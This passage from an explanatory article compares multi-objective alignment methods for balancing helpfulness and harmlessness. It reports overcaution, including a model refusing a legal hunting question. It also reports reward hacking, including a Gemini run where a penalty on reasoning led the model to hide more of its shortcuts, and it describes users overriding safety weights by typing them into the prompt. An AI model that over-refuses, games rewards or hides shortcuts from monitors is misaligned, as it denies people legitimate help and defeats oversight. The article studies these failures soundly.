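$$\frac{m - w_2\left(r_2(y^+) - r_2(y^-)\right)}{w_1}$$

Suppose the preferred answer is 1 point more helpful but 2 points less harmless, and the weights are equal. The best value of $m$ is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$, so the model should learn to favour the answer that people rejected when judging only helpfulness. MODPO is simpler to run than full reinforcement learning, but it still needs a reward model, and a separate training run for each set of weights.

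*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, February 2026) presents RACO, a method that removes the remaining reward model. RACO gives each objective its own comparisons and DPO loss, then corrects the weighted gradient when the objectives conflict. The correction's length is a fixed fraction $c$ of the weighted gradient's length, and the correction favours the objective that would otherwise do badly.

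For example, a model with two parameters might have a helpfulness gradient of (1, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−0.5, 1), each pointing towards improvement in its own objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their sum is (0.7, 0.2). A small step in that direction improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.70 but worsens harmlessness at a rate of 0.15. With $c = 0.5$, the corrected direction is about (0.54, 0.53), which improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.54 and harmlessness at 0.26.

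In a large model with noisy data, such corrections can favour an objective the user hardly cares about. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight. If the correction is 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness, and the user's weight on harmlessness is 20%, the cap reduces the harmlessness share to 20%, so helpfulness makes up 60% of what remains. But RACO then rescales the result to a fixed length, so the cap has no effect when the whole correction is on one objective, as in the earlier example.

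Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. RACO may therefore follow a better optimisation path or reach a better local solution, but it optimises for the same trade-offs as training with fixed weights. They report that RACO achieved better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

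### Accepting a temporary loss

RACO is designed to avoid harming any objective, but Tan and colleagues argue that too much caution can trap training at a poor compromise when a better one exists. Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus (PLC), lets one objective get worse for a while if the others gain enough.

For every token, PLC estimates an advantage $A_k$ on each objective, as D3PO does for each action. If a token is bad for objective $k$ but good for the others, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

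$$m_k = \frac{2}{1 + e^{S_k}}$$

where $S_k$ is the weighted advantage of the other objectives divided by the length of their weight vector, and the method's temperature setting is 1. The larger the gain elsewhere, the less the loss counts.

This rule could be dangerous when one objective is safety. With two objectives, dividing by the length of the weight vector cancels the user's weight, so $S_k$ is the other objective's advantage. Suppose a user puts 90% of the weight on harmlessness, and a token has an advantage of +3 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness. The weighted advantage is $0.3 - 0.9 = -0.6$, so ordinary training would make the token less likely. PLC multiplies the harmlessness term by 0.095 and gets $0.3 - 0.085 = 0.215$, so it makes the token more likely.

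Tan and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that this leniency fades as training settles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a public dataset of about 160,000 conversation pairs, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged the answers alongside the reward models. GAPO is a method based on multiple-gradient descent. The paper appears to have swapped the labels of the two specialists, so the names here follow their scores:

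| Method | Judge: helpful | Judge: harmless | Reward model: helpful | Reward model: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 5.79 | 8.47 | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 3.57 | 8.71 | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

PLC had the best average by both kinds of score. It did not become less safe on average, despite the risk in its rule.

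### A limit on harm

Safe RLHF, also from 2023, treats harmlessness as a requirement. Its developers asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained a reward model $r$ for the first and a cost model $c$ for the second. The language model then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

where $d$ is the permitted average cost. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty for harm during training, so nobody has to guess the right weight.

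The limit has the same weakness as the robot's limit on average safety. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 each and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. A developer who worries about rare, severe harm could limit the average cost of the worst answers instead. Only the helpfulness reward discourages the model from refusing too often, so a team that also worries about refusals could set a minimum for helpfulness.

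### Is the front fixed?

A measured Pareto front for helpfulness and safety shows only what one training method achieved. When Lee and colleagues changed nothing but the preferences used in training, the front moved, and with a poor choice of preferences it almost collapsed. People often describe each model as having a fixed exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. This is partly true because some trade-offs are impossible for a given model, set of prompts and scoring method.

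The size of the conflict also depends on the scoring method. In the PLC experiment, moving from the harmlessness specialist to the helpfulness specialist lowered harmlessness by 2.35 points according to the reward model but only 0.24 according to the judge. The two scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The rankings are clearer evidence, because the judge rated PLC more harmless than the harmlessness specialist, while the reward model rated it far less harmless. For a smaller model with about 1 billion parameters, the judge rated PLC above both specialists on both objectives.

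Some objectives barely conflict. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, one reward model scored how well a summary captured the main point, and the other scored whether it added anything false. The two scores were nearly independent, and many of the models' trade-offs were worse than others on both scores.

MORA, a method from May 2026, is based on the argument that one-sided training prompts account for part of the apparent ceiling. To see how that could happen, suppose in an invented case that 20% of prompts ask for something dangerous, where a full answer scores (10, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness and a refusal scores (0, 10). The other 80% are ordinary questions, where a good answer scores (10, 10). A model that answers everything averages (10, 8), and one that refuses only the dangerous requests averages (8, 10).

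Now suppose that every prompt used to teach harmlessness is dangerous. Refusing always gets the top harmlessness score, so the model may learn to refuse everything and average 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness. Gaining the last two points of harmlessness then appears to mean losing ten points of helpfulness. Better prompts would recover eight of those ten points, but not the other two, because the person asking for a bomb recipe wants something that no safe answer can provide.

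Before accepting a large loss of helpfulness for a small gain in safety, a team should check whether the model is refusing ordinary questions. If it is, the team has more to gain from better training data than from changing the relative weights of helpfulness and safety.

### When a better score hides worse behaviour

The points on these fronts are scores from reward models, and a language model can learn to raise those scores without improving on the qualities they are meant to measure. Lee and colleagues tested for this by rescoring each method's existing answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's front collapsed, although it had done well under the original reward models. Lee and colleagues conclude that RiC had fitted those original models more than the underlying qualities.

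A penalty can cause the same problem, as Google found while developing its Gemini models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

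Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), explains that the 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which it didn't mention. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An engineer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model took more shortcuts and left about four times as many unmentioned.

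The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model not to mention them. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

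The same could happen to a harmlessness score that rewards cautious wording. A model might learn to add warnings to dangerous instructions, and its point on the Pareto front would then show it as more harmless. Teams therefore need a measure of harm that is not part of the reward, such as having people read a sample of answers or having testers try to carry out the instructions. If they later train on that measure, they need a new one.

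### What the user's setting permits

When a user can set the safety weight, the extreme settings matter most. Lee and colleagues asked their trained model which animals people can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, moose, bears and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get the right licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

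The refusal protects nobody, since hunting is legal in many places and the middle answer was useful and responsible. It occurs because helpfulness has a weight of zero in the weighted sum, and refusing is a reliable way to avoid saying anything harmful.

The other extreme, a weight of zero on harmlessness, is more dangerous. The list of animals does little harm, but the same setting applies to every question, including one about making a bomb. The training reward then gives the model no reason to refuse, and any caution that remains comes from earlier training. The person who gets the answer chooses the setting, and the people a bomb would injure have no say in it.

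Developers can let users choose how cautious or detailed an answer to an ordinary question should be without letting them change the limit on serious harm. If the weights are plain text in the prompt, as in MAESTRO, the software also has to stop users from setting their own by typing, for example, "0% harmless".
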